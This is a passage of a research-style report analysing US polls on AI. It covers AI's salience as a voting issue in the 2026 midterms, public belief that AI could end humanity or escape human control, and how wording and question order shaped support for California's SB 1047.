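Many more people call AI important when they don't have to rank it against other issues. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the same July Pew survey, 49% of adults were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy. Fewer were very concerned about people being unable to find work (44%), but more were very concerned about gas prices (56%) and electricity prices (54%).

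In one survey, in the same week, 2% of adults named technology or AI as the issue they most wanted candidates to discuss, and 49% were very concerned about it. Changes in opinion over time and differences between polling firms can't explain the gap. Many people worry about AI but worry more about something else, or don't think of it until asked.

Mentioning AI may even create some of the worry. In a March 2026 survey in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI in the next year, but only 52% were concerned about a job loss in that period when the question gave no cause. Losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first. The survey had more than 6,000 respondents, so the four-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Mentioning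 AI probably brought to mind a specific danger that people had not considered when asked about job loss in general.

The highest figure comes from a poll for the Rainey Center, a think tank. Harbath reports in *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters call it essential or important that presidential candidates in 2028 have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. The question combines two subjects, and few voters would say that a president doesn't need a plan for protecting jobs, whatever they think of AI. The 81% also combines "essential" with "important", a much weaker word. The result shows that voters see AI as a proper subject for a presidential campaign, but it gives very little indication of whether a candidate without a plan would lose their votes.

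The next table arranges the polls roughly from the least to the most prompting.

| Poll | Date | What people were free to do | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | September 2026 | Name the most important problem in their own words | 1% (computers and technology) |
| Pew Research Center | July 2026 | Name one issue for candidates in their own words | 2% (technology or AI) |
| AP-NORC | December 2025 | Name up to five problems in their own words | 3% (technology, social media or AI) |
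| Navigator Research, competitive districts | May 2026 | Choose one issue from a list | 1% |
| Puck | July 2026 | Choose one issue from a list of 16 | 2% |
| Puck | July 2026 | Choose two issues from a list of 16 | 4% |
| Navigator Research, national | October 2026 | Choose five issues from a list | 21% |
| Daniller and colleagues | July 2026 | Rate their concern about AI in the economy | 49% very concerned |
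| Harbath | – | Rate how much a candidate's plan for AI and jobs matters | 81% essential or important |

The difference between 4% and 21% is only partly due to the number of choices. Navigator's figure is also three months newer than Puck's, and AI was becoming a higher priority during that time.

### How fast is AI rising?

In early 2026, Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance to voters, but found that it had risen more than any other issue over the past year. The exact rank means little on its own because it depends on how finely the pollster divides the other issues. A list with separate entries for inflation, wages and housing puts more economic issues ahead of AI than a list with a single entry for the economy. The increase is more informative, provided the firm kept its list about the same.

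The share of voters who included AI in their answers to Navigator's top-five question kept rising quickly, from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October. Navigator Research reports that no other issue it tested grew as much during the year. By October, AI was about level with crime and taxes but well behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (41%). Each increase is larger than chance would usually produce in random samples of 1,000 voters. Navigator uses an opt-in panel, but three increases in a row are still hard to attribute to chance.

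Gallup's series has barely moved over the same period. An earlier table from Gallup (2026) shows the technology category at 1% in December 2025, under 0.5% from January to March, and 1% again in April, so the 1% in August and September is no higher than in December. The surveys by Puck and Echelon Insights were also flat, at 4% for first and second choices combined, but they ended in July, before most of Navigator's increase.

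Both trends can be real. If a voter's ranking of AI rose from tenth to fourth, she would start including it in Navigator's top five, but her answer to Gallup would stay the same. Many Americans seem to have moved AI up in this way in 2026, though very few have put it first. AI still ranks at the bottom of other lists, as in the September poll for Alex Bores's group.

Interest in other issues has sometimes risen and stayed high and sometimes faded, so their history is a poor guide to what will happen with AI. Pew has asked voters since 1998 which issue they want candidates to discuss. Foreign policy and terrorism together drew 3% in October 1998 and 26% in June 2002, after the attacks of September 11, and were still at 21% in 2006. Gas and energy prices drew 12% in August 2006 but 1% in 2018. Interest can also fall sharply within a year. In AP-NORC's polls, mentions of abortion or women's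 rights fell from 16% in December 2024 to 4% in December 2025, and mentions of the environment fell from 21% to 12%.

Blue Rose Research argues that ranking AI as a separate issue is misleading, because voters see AI and the cost of living as parts of one threat from a system rigged for the elite. If so, some of the people who name inflation or the economy are also worried about AI. The firm's own polls make this plausible for jobs, since 72% of respondents were concerned that AI would drive down wages for people like them. But the polls don't show that people who complain about grocery prices have AI in mind. Blue Rose also works for Democrats, who would benefit from connecting AI to the issue voters care about most.

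### The 2026 midterm elections

The November elections were the first national elections after AI rose in Navigator's polls. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. That left about three in ten for all other issues, including immigration and health care.

*The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) reports that inflation and the cost of living motivated more voters than any other issue in a Navigator survey of 3,000 midterm voters. Health care, corruption, immigration and the war with Iran were also factors, but AI was not among the main findings. A month earlier, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reported similar priorities from a Pew survey. The economy came first, and clear majorities of both Republican and Democratic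 voters said the future of democracy was very important to their vote.

Few senior congressional staff members expected AI to be a top issue for voters. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Inflation and the cost of living were named by 93%, and AI or data centers by 6%. The share naming AI or data centers was similar among Democratic (7%) and Republican (5%) staff members.

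AI's absence from the headlines after an election is weaker evidence of low salience than the surveys by Puck, in which every voter could choose it. Voters filling in a form as they leave a polling place can't be expected to read a list of 39 issues, and a short list may leave AI out or cover it only through a related subject. Election polls are large enough to measure even a very minor issue when it is listed. ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) reports results from more than 79,000 voters, and in a random sample of that size, the margin of error for an issue chosen by 1% would be less than a tenth of a point.

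Some concern about AI may also appear in election polls as concern about a related issue, such as data centers. In Ohio, CBS News (2026) found that voters who opposed building data centers in their community favored Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won the Senate race.

### Which measure best predicts votes?

None of these polls directly tests which measure best predicts votes. To test that, researchers would need to interview the same people before and after an election and check whether those who ranked AI highly voted differently from otherwise similar people who didn't. Until someone does this, readers have to choose a measure by how closely its question resembles a real vote.

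Voters have to weigh all issues at once. The survey questions closest to this choice let them pick only one or two issues from a list that includes AI. Results from these questions suggest that in mid-2026 AI was the main issue for 1% or 2% of voters and one of the top two for 4%. Navigator's top-five question is probably less useful for predicting votes, since few people change sides over their fifth priority, but it is more useful as an early sign of change, because an issue is likely to enter people's top five before it becomes their first concern. Importance ratings such as the Rainey Center's 81% are the weakest guide to how people will vote, because a person can call every issue important and then vote on one of them.

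Even voters who rank AI first may not know which candidate to choose on that basis. Daniller and colleagues found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. An issue can decide someone's vote only if they think one candidate would handle it better than the other. Many voters see no such difference on AI, which would limit its effect on elections even if more people ranked it highly.

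Most voters had also made up their minds for other reasons. In the same survey, 42% of registered voters thought of their vote for Congress as a vote against President Trump, and 22% as a vote for him. Only 2% of Democrats and 3% of Republicans, counting independents who lean toward each party, planned to vote for the other party's candidate. More were undecided, including 15% on the Republican side, so a candidate with a popular position on AI could still win some votes.

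The possible effect on an election is small. If AI were the main issue for 2% of voters, who would otherwise split evenly between two candidates, and one candidate's position on AI won 60% of them, her margin would grow by 0.4 percentage points (2% × 20 points). That would not have changed the result in Ohio, where Brown won by about five points, but it could have decided the Senate race in Mississippi, where ABC News reported the morning after the election that a few dozen votes separated the candidates.

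## How many people think AI could end humanity?

Poll results on whether AI could end humanity range from 4% to 78% because the questions measure different beliefs. In April 2023, 4% of Americans picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. In September 2026, 78% saw at least a small risk of AI destroying humanity. When YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are about this possibility, usually a little under half have said they are concerned.

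### Concern about extinction

In early April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% in total.

Some readers objected that the two questions before it could have made people more concerned. One asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence. The other asked about pausing some AI development and quoted an open letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity".

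YouGov polled another 1,000 adult citizens a few days later with a different questionnaire. It dropped the question about AI overtaking human intelligence and moved the pause question after the extinction questions. YouGov first asked how likely humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 or a million years from any cause, and how concerned people were about that. It then asked about AI alongside eight other possible causes. People who said extinction by AI was impossible were not asked how concerned they were about it, so no one had to assume that AI could end humanity.

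The result hardly changed. This time 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, again 46% in total, and 10% thought extinction by AI was impossible.

This is good evidence that the earlier questions did not produce the 46%. It is weaker evidence about the effect of any single change, because YouGov made all the changes at once and did not run a split-sample experiment. Removing the open letter's warning could have lowered concern by a few points while the new opening questions about the end of humanity raised it by as much. A sample of 1,000 could also miss a real difference of about three points.

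AI came fifth of the nine causes in the second poll, with 46% at least somewhat concerned about it. Nuclear weapons (66%), world war (66%), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%) ranked above it, while an act of God (42%), an asteroid (37%), a global inability to have children (31%) and an alien invasion (25%) ranked below it. When YouGov asked how likely each cause was to wipe out humanity, AI came seventh, with 44% calling it at least somewhat likely.

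Although 25% expressed concern about an alien invasion, only 2% chose it when YouGov (2025) asked Americans in August 2025 to pick up to three of the most likely causes of extinction. Many people apparently say they are somewhat concerned about a catastrophe they consider very unlikely, so some of the 46% for AI probably reflects how terrible extinction would be rather than how likely people think it is.

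### Why named causes worry more people

Early in the second poll, before mentioning any cause, YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were concerned. More were concerned about nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic, climate change or AI ending humanity. Yet anyone concerned that AI could end humanity should also be concerned about humanity ending in general.

YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a broader event that includes it. The end of the human race is abstract, and people may not think through all the ways it could happen, while "nuclear weapons" gives them something to picture. Blue Rose Research found the same pattern when it asked about job loss. More people were concerned about losing a job to AI than about losing a job for any reason.

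The three-point gap for AI might be due to chance, but the 23-point gap for nuclear weapons can't be. Two YouGov surveys from 2026 show a similar pattern. In one, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, while in the other, 45% were concerned that AI would. AI is a technology, so the first figure should logically be higher, though the difference is small and the surveys had different respondents.

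### How likely, and how soon?

Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, argued that people answering YouGov's question about concern might be saying how probable extinction was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt about it. In April 2023 they surveyed 2,444 American adults for the think tank Rethink Priorities and asked about likelihood and worry separately.

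9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% thought so for within 50 years. The most common answer was "not at all likely". The 44% who called extinction likely in YouGov's poll that same month were answering a question with no time limit, so they could have been thinking of the distant future.

The answer options probably also affected the results. Elsey and Moss offered "slightly likely", which doesn't count toward the 9% or the 22%. Someone who chose that might well have chosen "somewhat likely" in YouGov's poll, which counts toward the 44%.

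The time frame in the question also affects how people answer about extinction from any cause. In YouGov's second poll, 18% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, and 51% thought so for a thousand years.

In a Rethink Priorities survey, 72% of people said they worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and society, while under 10% worried a lot or more. The question covered all of AI's negative effects, so the share who worried a lot about extinction must have been even smaller.

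Polls vary partly because they turn a probability into a yes or no. In another American survey, Rethink Priorities asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100. The median answer was about 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. Someone who put the chance at 15% could truthfully say that they were somewhat concerned, that extinction by AI was only slightly likely in the next 50 years, and that nuclear war was a more likely cause. They would be counted in YouGov's 46% but not in the 9% or the 22%.

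### Choosing or naming the likeliest causes

Concern about AI looks lowest when surveys ask people to compare it with other dangers. Elsey and Moss asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, and 4% of respondents chose AI. Nuclear war got 42%, and climate change, an asteroid impact and a pandemic (8%) also ranked above AI. The question records only each respondent's top choice, so someone who gave AI a 20% chance of ending humanity and nuclear war a 25% chance could give the same answer as someone who thought AI was harmless.

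More people choose AI when they can pick several causes. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, which allowed up to three choices, 16% chose "robots / artificial intelligence", placing it fifth of 11 named causes. Nuclear war led with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and a meteor or asteroid (22%).

Fewer people name AI when a survey doesn't give them a list of risks. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. AI appeared in 9% of responses, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise awareness of existential risks, had asked a similar open question earlier and found that about 7% of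 respondents in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands named AI.

When YouGov offered Britons a list in 2023, about 17% chose AI, compared with 9% in the survey that asked an open question. The open question should have favored every cause, because nearly everyone wrote down three answers, whereas YouGov's respondents chose about two on average. Climate change did get a higher share without the list (58%, against 38% with it), but AI got a lower one.

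Elsey and Moss suggest two reasons why people might pick AI from a list of possible causes of extinction but not name it unprompted. People may not think of AI until they see it on the list, but then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, which is less of a worry when the pollster has already offered it as an answer. The first reason seems more likely, because the anonymous online format should have reduced embarrassment.

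| Survey | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US, April 2023 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| YouGov, US, April 2023 | AI very or somewhat likely to end the human race, with no time limit | 44% |
| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | Extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| YouGov, US, August 2025 | AI among up to three likeliest causes, chosen from a list | 16% |
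| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | Extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
| Elsey and Moss, Britain, July–August 2024 | AI among three likeliest causes, in people's own words | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | AI the single likeliest cause, chosen from a list | 4% |

Asking people to choose among causes can also give a misleading picture of who worries about AI. In August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats put AI among their three choices. But 56% of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, which left Republicans with more choices for other dangers. Elsey and Moss offer a similar explanation for Britain, where supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK seemed the most likely to name AI and were much less likely to name climate change.

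### Has belief in extinction by AI grown?

YouGov has asked Americans about AI and the end of the human race several times since 2023.

| Date of survey | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 46% |
| April 7–11, 2023 | 46% |
| November 20, 2023 | 43% |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 43% |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 45% |

YouGov (2023) still found concern at 43% in November 2023, but MarketingProfs reports that it was down to 36% a year later. YouGov then found an increase from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June, and YouGov (2026) found 45% in April 2026. That put concern about extinction back where it had started, after three years of rapid progress in AI. The fall to 36% and the recovery to 45% are both larger than chance would usually produce in samples of about 1,100.

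General worry about AI, by contrast, has increased. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults for its Pulse survey between February and April 2025 and found that 56% worried about AI only a little or not at all, down from 72% in April 2023. A randomly chosen 2025 respondent would be more worried than a randomly chosen 2023 respondent about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Most of the increase had happened by the summer of 2024.

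Between 2023 and early 2025, Americans became more worried about AI in their daily lives, while fewer were concerned about extinction. Other effects of AI must explain most of the increase in daily worry. But people don't seem to see extinction and these other effects as rival concerns. In the Pulse survey, those who agreed that AI poses significant danger also tended to agree with a statement about bias and privacy.

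Concern could have changed within particular groups even though the national figure in YouGov's polls was stable. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Unless moderates became much less concerned, the national figure in the 2026 poll must be higher than in 2023.

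Older Americans are less concerned about extinction than younger ones. In the second poll of April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. In the Pulse survey, however, older people agreed more strongly that AI poses significant danger. Concern about extinction was higher among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often (63%) than among those who never used them (37%), so ignorance of AI doesn't explain it.

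### The polls of September 2026

Several polls in September 2026 found much higher figures. Around that time, two Anthropic employees said publicly that AI had a 10% chance of destroying humanity within ten years, and heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% of adults were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The 73% total is 28 points above YouGov's spring figure. But it is easier to be concerned that something "could potentially threaten" survival than that it "will cause the end of the human race", since a threat may not lead to extinction.

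More people also gave no opinion in YouGov's poll (18%) than in Quinnipiac's (about 2%). Among those with an opinion, 54% were concerned in YouGov's poll and 74% in Quinnipiac's. The difference in the share without an opinion therefore explains about eight points of the gap between the polls. The wording, the news and other differences between the surveys explain the remaining 20.

In an online poll that Public First ran for Politico on September 13–15, respondents rated the risk that AI could end humanity. About two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk, according to the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) less accurately describes the result as fear.

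The fullest breakdown is in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. It reports that 17% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 46% saw a large or moderate risk, 15% saw a small one and 7% saw none. The first two groups add up to Common Dreams' figure of 63%.

These polls show that by September 2026 few Americans dismissed the danger completely. Neither poll repeated YouGov's question, so they don't show that belief in extinction by AI nearly doubled in five months. Some of the concern may fade as the warnings drop out of the news.

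Many people who worry about AI and human survival may be thinking of people misusing AI rather than AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac University asked respondents which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Someone who expects a government to start a catastrophic war with AI weapons could answer "very concerned" to most of these questions without believing that AI would ever escape human control.

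### Concern about losing control

Concern over losing control of AI has held steady near 60% according to one claim, but has fallen from 67% to 36% according to another.

The supposed fall to 36% probably comes from mixing up different questions. Futurism reports a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 67% of Americans believed that AI would have consequences beyond our control. The 36% matches YouGov's late-2024 figure for concern about extinction. If these are the two polls being compared, the 36% came first, so concern can't have fallen to it from 67%. Someone could also easily expect AI to have uncontrollable effects on jobs or politics without being concerned about extinction.

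Little evidence supports the claim of a steady 60% either. Politico's 63% and the 61% among liberals are close, but both figures are about the end of humanity, and neither held steady over a series of polls.

Recent questions that mention human control or oversight produce higher figures. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 80% were concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making", including 57% who were very concerned. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in AP-NORC's September poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, reports that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

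The figures suggest that concern about control of AI is widespread among Americans and much more common than concern about extinction. But the 80% figure for oversight doesn't measure fear of an AI takeover alone, because "human oversight in decision-making" also covers cases such as an insurer letting software reject claims, which people have much more experience of. It is unclear whether concern about control has grown or shrunk since 2023, because the surveys didn't repeat the same questions.

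### Why do so few believers make AI a priority?

In May and June 2026, the online magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters about extinction and their political priorities. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI in their top two.

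These figures show how much the belief affects people's priorities. If 27% expected extinction and 25% expected it without ranking AI in their top two, the remaining 2% did both. The share of believers who prioritized AI was therefore:

(27% − 25%) / 27% = 2 / 27 ≈ 7%

That is barely more than the 6% of all voters who ranked AI in their top two. If the belief were unrelated to people's priorities, 6% of believers would have done the same, or 1.6% of all voters, which also rounds to 2%.

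The 7% is approximate because it depends on a small difference between two rounded numbers. The 27% could be anything from 26.5% to 27.5%, and the 25% anything from 24.5% to 25.5%, so the share who did both could be anywhere from 1% to 3% of voters, or about 4% to 11% of believers. Sampling error makes the range wider still, as 2% of the sample is only about 60 people. Believers might be considerably more likely than other voters to prioritize AI, or a little less likely, but roughly nine in ten of them ranked two other issues higher.

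These people may still care about AI, since a voter who ranked it third would count as one of them. But one might expect anyone who thought AI was likely to kill everyone to rank it above health care or immigration.

Many people who say AI could end humanity may not hold that belief firmly. Someone who has hardly thought about extinction can tick "likely" because the answer seems reasonable for a technology she distrusts, then never think about it again. Polls give some support for this. The share who expect extinction falls sharply when the question sets a date, and a quarter of Americans said they were concerned about aliens ending humanity.

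Some answers also look inconsistent. Android Central reports that in an October 2025 poll by YouGov for Yahoo, most Americans thought AI would one day destroy humanity, but 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least one in ten respondents must have given both answers. Both could be true, because people could destroy humanity with AI less intelligent than themselves, but respondents may not have thought the matter through.

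Voters may also give the risk low priority because it seems far off. A voter who expects extinction in 200 years can reasonably care more about this year's rent. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. He compares it to abortion, where polls did not show how much ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. The comparison is imperfect because people can't react to extinction afterward, so voters would have to respond to a lesser disaster or to visible warning signs.

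Rethink Priorities' results from 2023 fit this explanation. Daily worry about AI was more closely linked to expecting net harm from it than to expecting extinction. The researchers suggest that job losses and similar harms are easier to imagine, and that people may feel more able to do something about them.

That second suggestion is a form of helplessness, in which people accept that a danger is real but put it out of mind because they see no way to prevent it. The polls offer little direct evidence of this. The large majorities for regulation suggest that most people think the government could at least reduce AI's dangers. Voters may still feel helpless in a narrower sense, since about half of adults agree with neither party on AI policy. Experiments on messages about extinction would test such psychological barriers better than polls do.

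Expressive answering means using a survey question to show how one feels, whatever one believes about the question. A voter who is angry at technology companies might call extinction likely to condemn them. Expressive answering could partly explain why concern has risen among liberals but not conservatives, since President Trump has opposed slowing AI development. But liberals may also have become more convinced by the warnings.

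Rethink Priorities checked indirectly whether people were hiding or exaggerating their beliefs. It asked respondents to guess how many Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, on the theory that people are more candid about others than about themselves. The median guess was 13% and the average was 18%, while 9% of respondents said they held this view themselves. If many people had been exaggerating, the guesses should have been lower than 9%. But people may just be bad at guessing what others think, and the check is weak evidence about questions with no time limit, which people can more easily answer to express a feeling rather than a belief.

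The best supported of these explanations are that people don't hold the belief deeply and that they expect extinction to be far off. A pollster could find out which matters more by asking believers when they expect extinction to happen. If distance in time is the main reason, those who expect it within ten years should rank AI much higher than those who expect it in a century or more. The date should make little difference if the main reason is shallow belief. A sample the size of The Argument's, with about 800 believers, should be large enough to detect a big difference.

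## How much do wording and question order change support?

A hostile description can apparently reduce support for an AI law from a majority to a minority. In August 2024, two polls less than a week apart found 65% and 28% support for the same California bill. Milder wording changes have moved opinion much less in randomized experiments, but some of those experiments were too small to detect a moderate effect.

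### The polls on SB 1047

The bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of very large AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and take precautions. Developers who failed to do so would have been liable if their model caused a disaster. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Most voters probably knew little about it and had to rely on the pollster's description.

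The bill's supporters polled voters first, in May. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) found that 77% of likely voters supported the proposal. The American Prospect reports that the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety commissioned the survey. That group co-sponsored the bill; in California, a co-sponsor can be an outside organization that promotes a bill.

In July, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group, found 59% of California voters for the bill and 20% against (*California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*). In early August, it found 65% for and 25% against. The polling firm Bold Decision began interviewing four days later and found only 28% for and 46% against (Rosenblatt, 2024, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*).

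Three more polls followed in September, after the legislature passed the bill. Economic Security Project Action, another co-sponsor, published a national YouGov survey as *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). The AI Policy Institute wrote a new California poll with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, and published the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. USC's *State poll* (2024) reports a survey by three California universities with no stake in the bill.

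| Poll | Dates (2024) | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | May 18–22 | Dangers described, no opposing view | 77% | – | – |
| AI Policy Institute | July 9 | Both sides | 59% | 20% | 75% |
| AI Policy Institute | August 4–5 | Both sides | 65% | 25% | 72% |
| Bold Decision (Rosenblatt) | August 9–12 | Opponents only | 28% | 46% | 38% |
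| Economic Security Project Action | September 11–13 | Dangers described, no opposing view | 78% | 12% | 87% |
| AI Policy Institute with Ball | September 13–14 | Both sides | 62% | 25% | 71% |
| USC | September 12–25 | – | 57% | 15% | 79% |

The last column leaves out people who were neutral or unsure, because avoiding a side was easier in some polls than in others. It also shows that support did not clearly grow over the summer. AIPI's figure did rise from 59% to 65%, and then to 70% in a third poll in late August, according to The American Prospect. But between July and early August, opposition rose by five points and support by six, while the share taking neither side fell from 22% to about 10%. The six-point increase in support could also be due to chance, since the margin of error for the difference between those two polls is about seven points.

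### The Chamber of Commerce's question

Rosenblatt's memo on the Bold Decision poll does not name a client, but the California Chamber of Commerce almost certainly paid for the poll. The Chamber got the result into Politico's California newsletter just before the State Assembly's final votes, but did not at first publish the full results. Denise Davis defended the wording on the Chamber's behalf when The American Prospect asked about it. Bold Decision was also one of two firms that ran the Chamber's own voter survey that November, according to CalChamber's *The People's Voice* (2025).

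Bold Decision first told respondents that SB 1047 would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". Respondents then read that the law could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats". Finally, they read a warning that burdensome regulations could drive companies, investment and jobs out of California. Bold Decision then asked for their opinion "given everything you just read".

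The question did not mention safety tests or catastrophic harm, and it gave no argument for the bill. A respondent who knew nothing else about SB 1047 would have had no reason to favor it, so the 28% support is perhaps more surprising than the 46% opposition. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill made the same point to The American Prospect and called the item a push question.

The wording also misleadingly suggested that the bill would fine small startups for disobeying bureaucrats. The bill covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on training a model, which was more than the estimated cost of any model known at the time. Some startups can raise that much, but few people would consider them small. The attorney general could sue if a model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, and the developer had either ignored its own safety plan or fallen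 short of industry best practices.

Davis replied that the question came directly from the bill's language, and pointed to its text on penalties. Wiener said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". His claim is too strong, because the bill did propose a new state body to oversee developers at the time Bold Decision conducted the poll.

Bold Decision had prepared respondents for the argument about jobs with an earlier question. It told them that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years, when the state had only about 18 million jobs in total. It then asked how important it was for California to lead the AI industry, and 80% said very or somewhat important. They then read that SB 1047 might send the industry elsewhere, so supporting the bill would have seemed inconsistent with the answer they had just given.

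This could have caused a large question order effect, but nobody can tell how large, because Bold Decision asked everyone the earlier question.

The neutral option matters less. It drew 26%, only slightly more than the 22% who chose "not sure" in AIPI's July poll. Counting every neutral respondent as a supporter would raise support for the bill to only 54%.

Rosenblatt's summary states that voters "express great concern" that laws such as SB 1047 may hamper innovation and hurt jobs and the economy, but none of the five questions asked whether people had those concerns. Respondents read a warning along those lines and then opposed the bill more often than they supported it.

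### Did AIPI's questions push too?

An opinion piece in The Guardian acknowledges that opponents of SB 1047 dismissed the favorable polls as biased because groups sympathetic to the bill had conducted or commissioned them. AIPI's stated aims give some grounds for suspicion. They are to show that the public has valid concerns about AI, to "both gauge and shape public opinion", and to pressure lawmakers.

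AIPI's main question in July was nevertheless much fairer than Bold Decision's. The full questionnaire appears in the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). The question about the bill came first, so no earlier question about AI could affect the answers, and it included arguments from both sides. The opponents' arguments came last, just before respondents answered, and covered red tape, companies leaving the state and harm to small developers.

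The question's wording still favored the bill. It described developers as liable only if their models caused catastrophic harm and they "did not take appropriate precautions", and few people would object to holding a careless company responsible for a catastrophe. It also left out the new state body that would oversee developers. In the arguments it presented, supporters warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons, while opponents accused supporters of "fear mongering", which criticizes the supporters without naming a drawback of the law.

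Some of the later questions were more leading. AIPI asked about eight parts of the bill, including safety measures "to prevent hazardous capabilities and risks to public safety", which 74% supported and 5% opposed. When AIPI asked about creating the Frontier Model Division, the proposed oversight body, 53% supported it, 13% opposed it and 34% were unsure. People may have preferred the safety measures to the new office, but the question about safety measures also mentioned a benefit, public safety, that almost nobody opposes.

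AIPI also asked whether the bill was too aggressive (14%), just right (60%) or not aggressive enough (25%), with no "don't know" option. At the start of the survey, 22% had been unsure whether they supported the bill. They had to pick one of the three answers, and "just right" is the natural choice for someone without an opinion.

In August, one answer option combined keeping the bill as it was with the statement that "we need to take a safety first approach". It got 55%, against 23% for making the bill less strict. Some people may have chosen it more for the statement about safety than for keeping the bill unchanged.

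Support was also weaker when AIPI asked what politicians should do. AIPI's press release led with the 59% who supported the bill, but only 47% wanted their state legislators to vote for it, with 15% against and 38% unsure. 38% said they would be more likely to vote for a representative who supported the bill, 16% said less likely, and 47% said it would make no difference.

The answer options explain one of the biggest differences among the favorable polls. In AIPI's July poll, 52% wanted Newsom to sign the bill, 14% wanted him to veto it, and 34% chose "not sure". The national YouGov poll offered only two options, and 80% wanted him to sign it while 20% wanted him to reject it. Among AIPI respondents who picked a side, 79% (52/66) wanted him to sign, almost exactly the YouGov figure. The match is partly luck, since AIPI's sample was from California and YouGov's was national.

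Economic Security Project Action's press release *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) used the higher figure, 80%, in its headline. When the same poll asked directly about support and included a "not sure" option, 78% supported the bill.

### A question both sides helped to write

After critics objected to earlier polls, AIPI worked on a new question with Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was skeptical of regulating AI. The question was nearly 150 words long and mentioned audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. Each side's argument was just under 40 words long. The result was 62% for and 25% against, close to the 65% and 25% AIPI found in early August. This is good evidence that AIPI's earlier wording had not created the majority.

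Even this question may have favored the bill slightly. It gave the bill's full name, which begins "Safe and Secure Innovation", and put the supporters' argument last. Its argument against the bill was that the law could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI (models anyone can download and adapt). This may be the strongest objection for an expert such as Ball, but most voters probably care more about jobs, so the Chamber's warning about companies leaving the state might have persuaded more of them.

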